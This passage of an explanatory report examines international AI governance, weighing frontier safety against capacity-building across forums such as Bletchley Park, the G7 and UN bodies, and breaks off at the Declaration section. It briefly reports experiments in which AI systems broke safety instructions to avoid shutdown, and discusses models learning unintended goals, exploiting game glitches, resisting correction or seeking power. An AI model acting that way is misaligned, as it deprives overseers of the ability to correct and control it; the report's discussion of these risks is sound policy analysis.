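# Capacity-building or frontier safety: who sets the agenda in international AI governance

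## The two agendas and the forums where they compete

International AI governance consists of the meetings, declarations, expert reports and institutions through which governments try to deal with artificial intelligence together. Most of it is non-binding. It took much of its present shape after November 2023, when the British government invited states and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. Since then, two subjects have competed for governments' attention. One is how to keep the most capable models, which a few companies build, from causing severe harm. The other is how to help the many countries that do not build such models to use, test and regulate AI. A forum can take up both, but time, money and expert staff are scarce, so someone has to decide which subject gets priority.

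### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as opposed to systems designed for a single job. A handful of companies build these models, mainly in the United States and China. Most people encounter them as chatbots, which can draft a letter or answer a question about a rash. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts who assess evidence and do not make policy.

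Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from these models, chiefly catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Before a new model is released, for example, testers routinely ask it for help making a dangerous pathogen, then check whether it refuses and how much its answer would help a beginner. Loss of control is harder to picture, but there is laboratory evidence of its beginnings. The Panel reports experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

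Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, data, computing power, connectivity and institutions to use, test and govern AI. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the saved eyesight to the software combined with an existing care network, which made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. Building such networks and training the people who run them is capacity-building, and it need not involve frontier AI. In a second brief, published in November 2026, the Panel named three routes open to a country: use existing systems, adapt openly available models, or build its own. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) that the Panel added that results on any route depend on investment in data, suitable computing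 power, skills, workflows and institutions.

Deployment risk is harm that arises from how and where people use a system, including the surrounding institutions and languages, as well as from what the model can do. The Scientific Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs over mobile-money services in local languages. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. Testers who work only in English would probably miss the problem.

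The two agendas also overlap in the case of the scam, so whether it counts as a "safety" problem depends on who is running the meeting. The faulty safeguard may belong to a frontier model, but speakers of the language are best placed to find the fault, and they need the skills and equipment to test for it.

### Power over the agenda

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which problems a forum discusses and which it never takes up. The classic accounts come from American political science. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) observed that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts but only a few become significant. He argued that institutions do much of the selecting. Every form of political organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and suppresses others,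 because "organization is the mobilization of bias". He compared this to the rules of football, which allow certain kinds of violence and penalise the rest. He added that a conflict can also be stopped early if it has no arena, or if no public body has the authority to deal with it.

Schattschneider also thought that opponents can rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever defines the alternatives gains power by doing so. He expected intense conflicts to displace milder ones, and he thought the greatest danger to a cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that drew public attention away, rather than a direct attack. By this reasoning, a sufficiently alarming debate about loss of control would push capacity-building off an agenda even if nobody spoke against it. A summit devoted to investment and access could do the same to frontier safety.

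In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) asked how anyone could detect such power. Robert Dahl and other political scientists of the time studied concrete decisions and recorded who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that this captures one face of power, in which A openly takes part in a decision that harms B. In the other, A only sustains the values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of the public domain. When this succeeds completely, there is no decision to examine. One of their cases was a citizens' commission in New Haven, Connecticut, which Dahl had judged virtually powerless because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might instead be so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would fight, which would fit the record equally well. They also acknowledged that people who dominate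 in this way may not know it if nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

If silence can count as evidence of power, the theory becomes very hard to refute, and Dahl had already insisted that claims about a ruling elite be tested against actual decisions. International AI politics partly avoids this problem because several forums with different members deal with the same technology. When an issue is missing from one forum but tops the agenda at another with a wider membership, lack of interest is a poor explanation for its absence from the first. The comparison with New Haven is also limited, because both texts concern politics inside the United States, whereas a government that dislikes an international forum's agenda can stay away or start its own.

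### Six ways to set an AI agenda

The practical means are fairly mundane:

- choosing who gets an invitation
- defining the terms
- writing the evidence report
- choosing what testers test
- paying
- controlling access to the models

Within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 group of wealthy democracies brought executives of frontier AI companies to meet with its leaders in Évian, France, and the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, compares the two meetings. Because they invited such different participants, the meetings could be expected to raise different problems.

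Definitions matter because key terms are still unsettled. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group convened by the Secretary-General, notes in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that standards bodies share no agreed definition of fairness, safety or transparency. A host who takes "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe excludes harms such as mobile-money scams from the discussion. Hosts can also drop the word. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that Britain and the United States had both renamed their safety institutes by 2025, the year in which the summit series replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action".

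Governments can now use two large evidence reports to see which AI problems have science behind them. The states at Bletchley Park commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, which covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, including health, education, agriculture, economics and human rights. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first project and co-chairs the second with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the difference in coverage comes more from the two mandates than from who leads the work. Both groups can report only on existing research, and the Scientific Panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings.

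According to the Panel, frontier model developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own products, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The tests also reflect only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Risks that no test measures have little chance of reaching a summit declaration.

Funding has a similar effect. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, governments had neither the will nor the money to create ambitious new institutions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training at the summit, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed it in its slides among the summit's results. Training is a good use of money, but Google chose it, and a state that wanted funds to audit Google's models would have had to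 find them elsewhere.

Access to the models is the least visible of these means because it requires no forum. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Scientific Panel concludes that those firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, release and access. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves, with no external verification. Developers have less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish. They cannot revoke access, and a country can use the models while keeping sensitive data at home, but developers also cannot see or stop misuse.

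### Who belongs to which forum

The invited summits began at Bletchley Park and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government draws up the guest list and proposes the theme, so both can change completely from one meeting to the next. Companies and researchers attend alongside states. The Bridgetown summit of November 2026 was a hybrid because Barbados and the UN hosted it together.

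The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD is a larger organisation of mostly high-income economies, and its members decide whom to admit. China belongs to neither, but both have issued AI principles or statements that reach well beyond their membership.

Of the forums discussed here, only UN bodies are open to every state as of right. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI and created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis as well as from the United States and China. Specialised agencies have their own programmes, such as UNESCO's work on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union's annual summit on useful applications.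 The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI complained in 2024 that none of these bodies had a mandate to cover AI governance as a whole.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, the institutes' international network grew out of an American initiative, and its work includes joint testing of frontier models. To participate fully, a government needs people who can run such tests, but the Scientific Panel judges that even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

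### Two figures behind the dispute

Much of the argument over these forums relies on a pair of statistics. The Scientific Panel, citing a study by Pilz and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. UN News (2026) combined the first two shares and reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the total.

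The data cover only known machines, so they omit any that companies or armies keep secret. They also record where the hardware is, not who uses it. A firm in Nairobi can rent time on a supercomputer in Virginia, although its supplier can withdraw the service. Counts of models look less lopsided. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13, which gives China about a third of the models on 15% of the known computing power. ("Notable" is a broader category than "frontier".) Neither country controls the whole supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines for advanced chips and TSMC in East Asia makes the leading-edge chips themselves, each with 80% or more of its market.

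Still, the concentration is real, and it can be used to argue for either agenda. If two countries hold most of the means to build frontier AI, a small meeting that includes them and their companies might be enough to deal with its dangers. But the same concentration leaves most other states dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, which is a reason to put capacity first.

The other statistic is about participation. Seven countries belong to all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 belong to none. It comes from the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries. They took seven texts or processes and recorded which states had endorsed or joined each one:

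- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Forty-four states took part in one or two of the seven, and 24 took part in three to six. The absences follow a clear regional pattern.

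| UN regional group | States | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| African Group | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |

The "seven" in this statistic is largely a product of the method, since one of the initiatives is a G7 statement and only G7 members could score seven out of seven. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the experts left out. They excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Nearly every state belongs to those bodies, so including their texts would leave few states or none at zero. The experts also excluded regional initiatives and gave no credit for membership of the African Union or the European Union alone. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and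 Raji, 2026) describes the continental AI strategy that the African Union's 55 members have had since July 2024, which does not count towards the score. The experts therefore measured membership of selective, mostly Western-led initiatives, which is narrower than participation in AI governance. Signing a text is also weak evidence of having influenced it.

Even with these reservations, exclusion on this scale is serious. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted in its slides that 9 of the 118 rank among the top 60 AI nations, so the lack of an AI sector cannot explain every absence. Okolo and Raji argue that the OECD principles, the Global Partnership's principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in the Global South, and that these countries may end up conforming to frameworks that overlook their circumstances.

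The description of these 118 states has become less precise with repetition. The advisory body wrote that they were party to none of the "sampled" initiatives. In its press release, the United Nations called them "missing entirely". UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes them as "absent from major AI governance discussions", and the Scientific Panel repeated that description in July 2026, citing UNCTAD. Chesterman, principal researcher for the advisory body, rounds the figure to a hundred and describes the sample as the seven most important initiatives.

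No newer count appears to have replaced the figure of 118, which the Panel and Chesterman both still used in the second half of 2026. It predates the Paris and New Delhi summits and the Global Dialogue, to which every UN member was invited, so it is best read as a record of which countries had joined which initiatives by September 2024.

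## The arguments for putting each problem first

Most people in this debate want to keep both agendas, but they disagree about which should come first when a government or a forum cannot do both well. Writers from the Global South argue on both sides.

### Frontier safety first

The main argument for putting frontier safety first is that severe harm would cross borders. A pathogen designed with a chatbot's help would spread to countries that had never licensed the chatbot. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) report that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, acknowledged a possible existential threat from "superintelligent" AI, and that the UN secretary-general ranked the risk with nuclear war. They also quote the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who warned that international rules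 for AI are "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* compares weak national rules to a leaky bucket. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, youth advocates mostly from the Global South, give the example of the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. Infant formula containing melamine, a toxic chemical, harmed more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia imposed bans.

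Software is harder to stop at the border than physical goods, as *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper defines highly capable AI as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks. A government can order internet providers to block such a system, but users can get round the block with a virtual private network. It can also try to cut off the computing power that runs the model, but it may not know which data centres to target, and they may be abroad. The paper concludes that domestic measures have limited use and that governments should try to influence these systems while companies are still developing them.

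A country without AI companies is therefore still exposed, in some ways more than the countries that have them. Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour, and if AI can do the work of call centres and IT departments, companies in rich countries have less reason to send that work abroad. The paper also predicts deadlier armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule, stronger manipulation and deeper cultural subordination. The worst case is mass death caused by a system with the wrong goals. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers, and raters sometimes approve of behaviour that only looks right. This can teach a model a goal that nobody intended, and a capable enough system might resist correction or seek power in pursuing it. The paper's evidence for this step in 2024 was modest, such as a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. The Scientific Panel's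 more recent examples, of systems that broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown, are closer to the feared behaviour.

Most of the harms on this list also depend on who uses the technology and how. A police force, for example, can misuse facial recognition without a frontier model. The paper strongly supports paying attention to frontier AI but gives less support for postponing other work.

The argument about control is more practical. Thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries deploy AI, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A rule that binds those few companies could protect everyone who uses their products, and inspectors would know where to go. But in 2023 Abungu and colleagues listed several points of control that countries other than the United States and China might hold. Companies could train models on supercomputers in India, which had built 18 under a national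 programme, or in cloud data centres elsewhere in the Global South. They also hire workers in poorer countries to rate models' answers. And skilled programmers anywhere can adapt an open-weight model into something more dangerous. This weakens the argument, because each open-weight release gives a regulator more people to watch.

African governments have mostly given frontier safety a low priority. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated all 14 strategies high for emphasis on development, but only two (Nigeria's and Morocco's) high for emphasis on safety, and six low. The risks that governments did discuss were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Governments said very little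 about the concentration of power or increasingly capable frontier systems. The ratings are the two researchers' judgement and have no comparison group outside Africa, so they cannot show that African governments are unusual, and Iluobe and Selvan do not claim that they are.

One explanation treats AI safety as a luxury good, which governments pursue once they have met basic needs. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. In 2022 only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had it, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already arrived, so these problems cannot wait. This is a good reason to deal with deployment risk. Their case for frontier safety depends more on a second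 reply, that infrastructure, standards and supplier relationships are hard to change once they are in place, so a government that waits ten years may find that others have settled the rules.

### Capacity first

Liz Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she argues that the frontier agenda is legitimate but incomplete because it overlooks deployment risk. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, an automated welfare system that allows no appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause all of these harms.

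She also argues that many safety measures assume a functioning state. A transparency report is useful only if a journalist reads it, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation. This is the core of the case for capacity, because it applies to frontier rules as well. A country that adopts an excellent testing standard is no safer if it has nobody to run the tests.

Orembo gives examples but no count, and the claim that deployment causes most present harm appears to be unmeasured. The claim is plausible almost by definition, because the catastrophes that frontier safety is meant to prevent have not happened. A count of today's victims would leave out those catastrophes, so it could not settle which problem should come first.

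Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, document altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and an attempt to use ChatGPT to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, banned the accounts behind the Ghanaian attempt and published the details, so Ghana's protection came from the developer. The researchers found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states measured. They want an African AI safety institute, test sets for at least 25 African languages and an early warning system.

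Their Ugandan example is more awkward for the capacity agenda. Police there said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents. Training and equipment make a state more capable without making it more willing to protect its critics. Segun and colleagues put the human rights of vulnerable people first in their action plan, which would be an important condition on any aid.

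The shortage of resources is easier to show. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. Expertise is also scarce. South Africa, one of the better-equipped countries on the continent, withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 because it contained citations that an AI system had made up. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own testing institute and proposes a shared one under the African Union. Tombe (2026) likewise argues in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance will not be enough without stronger regional and national responses.

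Going without AI also has drawbacks. LaForge (2024) observes in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the failure to use AI where it would have improved crops, diagnoses and lessons.

The remaining argument is about legitimacy. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, which found that two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. Okolo and Raji object to a process in which other countries take no part or sign a text that someone else has finished. They want those countries to help write it from the start. Podar and colleagues warn that governments may dismiss rules made without them as neo-colonial and refuse to comply.

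Their example is the UN's Global Compact for Migration, which several states abandoned before its adoption in 2018. The United States was among them, so the example mainly shows that a widely negotiated text can still lose a powerful state's support. Taking part in drafting does not guarantee support either. Okolo and Raji note that five Latin American states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Inclusion probably makes rules fairer, but there is less evidence that it makes countries follow them.

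### Which agenda suits the companies

Critics suspect each agenda of serving the developers. LaForge argues that the Bletchley Park summit, the G7's work and the calls for a pause all aim to contain AI, which would "cement the power of large rich-world incumbents". As in other industries, a large company can pay for licences and reports more easily than a start-up in Nairobi can. Critics also question whose harms count, and the narrowness of the research supports their complaint. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports no attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm in the AI safety literature it covers.

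Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, heard similar concerns at a meeting of companies, campaigners and researchers in February 2026. Participants said that a few frontier companies dominate the discussion of acceptable risk, and that too much attention to frontier dangers could hide harm that is already happening. But they also complained that companies increasingly portray safety checks as barriers to innovation. If strict checks simply helped the dominant companies, those companies should be asking for more of them. A company can still talk about distant dangers while resisting inspections in the near term. That is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for having rules. Lighter duties for small developers would also meet part of LaForge's objection. Abungu and colleagues suggested this in 2023 for programmers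 who adapt open models.

Others suspect the opposite, that talk of development helps companies avoid scrutiny. Abungu and colleagues imagined poorer countries coming to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth. Such countries might support weaker international rules, neglect their own data protection laws and tolerate poor labour standards to keep data work cheap. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that large technology firms influence governments' priorities, and think this partly explains why safety ranks so low.

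Some advocates of capacity ask for more scrutiny as well as more money. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN from a civil society coalition, calls for international public funding for a network of AI research centres. It also calls for binding standards, compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems go into use, and audits afterwards. Podar and colleagues want safety institutes in the Global South as a form of capacity-building. Capacity-building that includes the power to inspect is hard to describe as an escape from scrutiny, although a package of free courses and cloud credits would be more open to that charge.

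Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reject the choice between capacity-building and frontier safety and call safety a condition of lasting innovation. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual GDP. They do not attribute that attack to AI, but they expect frontier models to make such attacks more frequent and severe. Money spent on securing ministries would therefore serve both agendas. The overlap is limited, because securing ministries does not stop a developer in California from losing control of a model.

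### Four kinds of country

"The Global South" may be too broad a category to have one agenda. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, sort its countries into four main types by their AI capability and what they want from AI governance. They grade capability on five dimensions: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. There is no top grade, because they judge that virtually no country in the group approaches the United States or China across the board. They infer what a government wants from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships.

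| Type | Capability | Examples | Usual approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | Use AI for farming, health and public services | Plans without the means to carry them out |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam | Agree flexible regional guidelines | Guidelines with little binding force |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates | Build national infrastructure and promote their own rules | National interests that conflict with those of poorer states |
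| External-embedding | Weak | Fiji, Cambodia, most Caribbean states | Adopt outside rules and seek help through regional bodies | Dependence on foreign technology, capital and rules |

Developing countries have different interests in AI governance. Cai and Guan count 296 data centres in India and three in Rwanda. India can hope to bargain over where companies train frontier models, while Rwanda has more reason to ask for electricity, connectivity and trained staff. Cai and Guan warn that India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can speak for developing countries while pursuing an advantage over them.

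Some of the paper's placements are debatable. It puts Uruguay in the weakest group and South Africa and Mexico in the strongest, although Uruguay ranks 55th on the index of government AI readiness that the paper uses, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th). The paper covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, uses data from different years, and presents its types as a snapshot. Its main recommendation, that real inclusion means providing capability and not just a place in discussions, also fits well with what China offers these countries.

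The typology weakens any claim to speak for the whole Global South, but it does not rule out cooperation among its countries. Most of these countries do not control the core of the AI supply chain. Cai and Guan expect them to form loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. A country might join one coalition on access and another on frontier testing.

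### When capacity means a purchase

A government can spend its whole capacity budget on foreign products and end up more dependent. Segun and colleagues see signs of "something of a digital land grab" in Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and in the growing presence of Alibaba and Microsoft. Cai and Guan describe three ways weaker states stay dependent: they rely on foreign suppliers for models, cloud services and chips, they have no domestic investors to fund an alternative, and they copy rules that leave little room for local needs. Cambodia's suppliers are mainly Chinese and Japanese firms, and because suppliers determine data flows and technical standards, the regulator has little left to enforce.

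Expensive technology can also be unsuited to local conditions. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame a failure to consider local risks.

But refusing to buy could leave these countries without a system, since few of them could build a substitute soon. Cai and Guan recommend systems that are "usable, maintainable, and exitable". The system should meet a real public need, local staff should be able to keep it running, and the contract and data formats should let the government change supplier. However, the countries that most need an exit clause have the least power to demand one. Joint purchasing would help, as would the shared procurement guidelines that Cai and Guan propose.

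### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, a country of five million people has $10 million a year to spend on AI risk. Systems already in use cost it $50 million a year through fraud, faulty decisions and similar harms. It also faces a 1% chance each year of a frontier disaster that would cost $5 billion, or $50 million a year on average. Both problems have the same average annual cost, so any difference in the results comes from what the country can do about each.

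Suppose first that it spends the whole budget on local testing and regulators act on the findings. This prevents 30% of the losses from deployment and saves $15 million.

Now suppose the country spends the $10 million on frontier safety research instead. The world spends $1 billion a year on such research, and doubling that would reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth. The country adds 1% to the total, so it reduces the chance by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%. On average this saves the country $50,000, or one three-hundredth of what local testing saves.

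Diplomacy lets countries combine their efforts. Suppose sixty similar countries campaign for a rule that no company may release a frontier model without outside testing. If the developers' governments adopted and enforced it, the rule would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.8%, which is worth $10 million a year to each country. Each country spends $500,000 on diplomats and technical advisers, and together they raise the campaign's chance of success by 25 percentage points.

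| Spending | Assumed effect | Average saving to the country per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million on local testing | Prevents 30% of deployment losses | $15 million |
| $10 million on frontier research | Cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.999% | $50,000 |
| $500,000 as one of 60 coalition members | Coalition adds 25 points to the chance of a rule that cuts the risk to 0.8% | $2.5 million |

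The same $500,000 would have saved $750,000 if spent on testing, so the coalition is a better use of it. The best of the three plans puts $9.5 million into testing and the rest into the coalition, which saves $16.75 million.

This result depends on the coalition needing each of its members. If one country stayed out and the coalition's influence fell by only a sixtieth, that country would lose about $42,000 and could spend its $500,000 on testing instead. Every member has the same incentive to stay out. Joining is in a country's own financial interest only if its presence raises the coalition's chance of success by at least 7.5 percentage points. That could happen if the coalition were close to a threshold, if other countries followed its lead, or if a forum required consensus.

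Other assumptions matter as well:

- **Whose losses count.** The country counted only its own. If it cared equally about 199 similar countries, the research would be worth $10 million, which is close to the value of local testing.
- **The size of the disaster.** Research would match testing if the disaster cost the country $1.5 trillion. Anyone who gives great weight to preventing human extinction will find that a low bar.
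- **What the research adds.** A small team that finds a dangerous fault in a language nobody else tests could achieve far more than its share of world spending suggests.
- **Whether anyone acts.** Local testing saves nothing if the regulator cannot make a bank or ministry fix the fault. The coalition's rule saves nothing if the United States and China do not enforce it.

Abungu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position without a calculation. They expect domestic measures against highly capable AI to achieve little, and recommend forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments.

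Such coalitions have sometimes succeeded. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property required all members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. During the AIDS crisis, African states and allies including Brazil and India demanded more freedom to protect public health. In 2001 the organisation's members confirmed that governments could license cheaper generic versions, and in 2003 they allowed countries without enough manufacturing capacity to import them. But these states belonged to the organisation whose rule they wanted to change, and AI has no equivalent body with binding rules for developers.

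### Climate and nuclear precedents

Climate law offers a way to give countries different duties under one agreement. The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" means that all states share the problem, but those with more resources and greater past emissions should do more. It is part of the UN's climate convention, and at the 2015 Paris conference India insisted that it apply throughout the new agreement. Under the final text, developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. Abungu and colleagues give India and its supporters much of the credit, though they infer this from the match between the demand and the outcome.

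The Global Digital Justice Forum wants the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to be a basic norm for AI. The principle would work well for deciding who pays, since the few countries with most of the computing power and the companies could fund testing and training elsewhere. It works less well for deciding who may be exempt from safety duties. India was already the world's third-largest carbon emitter when it argued for lighter duties, and a developing country with a growing AI industry could make a similar argument while hosting the training of a dangerous model. Emissions also accumulate from many sources over decades, whereas one badly controlled model might cause a disaster by itself. It would be safer to base safety duties on a model's capability and vary only funding and technical help by country.

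The nuclear precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Abungu and colleagues credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a group mainly of Global South states, with making the treaty's review process more equal. It is less clear that the movement changed the underlying bargain, since the recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

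An AI version of the nuclear bargain would lack the main thing the weaker side could offer, which was its own restraint. Most countries have no frontier AI programme to give up, so the restraint would have to come from the United States, China and their companies, which would also be supplying the help. Other countries could offer sites for data centres, access to their markets, or controls on people who adapt open models, but only some have much to offer. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors can count and seal nuclear material, but anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them.

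The technical assistance is easier to transfer to AI. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency builds safety and security standards into its wider training and infrastructure programmes, so a country receives the technology together with the means to run it safely. An AI fund could do the same by paying for computing equipment on condition that the recipient tests the systems it runs and reports serious faults to their developers.

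## Bletchley Park and Seoul: a frontier safety agenda set by invitation

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak agreed with President Biden that Britain would host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Sunak hoped to make Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported. The summit could have covered automated welfare decisions or police cameras, but by the end of September the British government had narrowed its subject to frontier AI.

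### How Britain chose the subject

The UK government published five objectives for the AI Safety Summit in early September, the same week it began formal talks with other countries. Three mentioned frontier AI by name, and another concerned safety research. The last was to show how safe development would let AI do good worldwide. Countries and organisations working on frontier models had already been invited, according to *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, an article by the British trade association techUK. Other governments could still negotiate the wording of a declaration, but Britain had decided its subject.

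The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a scope paper published on 25 September, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether to one person or the whole world. This definition would cover a faulty system that cut off a family's benefits. The paper then limited the summit to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

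The government said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation. It thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal with them better, and it did not want to duplicate their work. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, attributed the short guest list to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

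This was a reasonable way to plan two days of talks. But the government referred everything else to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, all of which have selective membership. Most African governments had not joined these "existing international processes" either. Four of the seven initiatives behind the UN advisory body's later figure of 118 came from these organisations.

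### Who came

The Declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. Three of the countries are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two are Latin American (Brazil and Chile). The Asian participants included China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. No Caribbean or Pacific island state took part. A week before the summit, UKTN (2023) had expected South Africa to attend, but South Africa is not on the final list.

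The scope paper said that Britain would invite a small number of countries and organisations that had "already done thinking in this area". This criterion favours governments that already employ AI specialists. It also works against governments that were excluded in the past, since a ministry that nobody has consulted is less likely to have a position on frontier models. But Britain did bring the United States and China to the same meeting, which probably mattered more for a summit about frontier AI than the number of countries present.

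The rest of the UK government's guest list was just as uneven. By UKTN's count, half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Among the academic and civil society organisations, one was African (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one was Latin American (the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina).

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. China, India and all the African and Latin American participants were absent. The resulting UK government statement gave governments a growing role in external testing of frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".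 Kenya had no frontier developer, so it had no models of its own to test. Australia had none either but attended, which suggests that invitations depended on alliances as well as industry.

### What the Declaration promises

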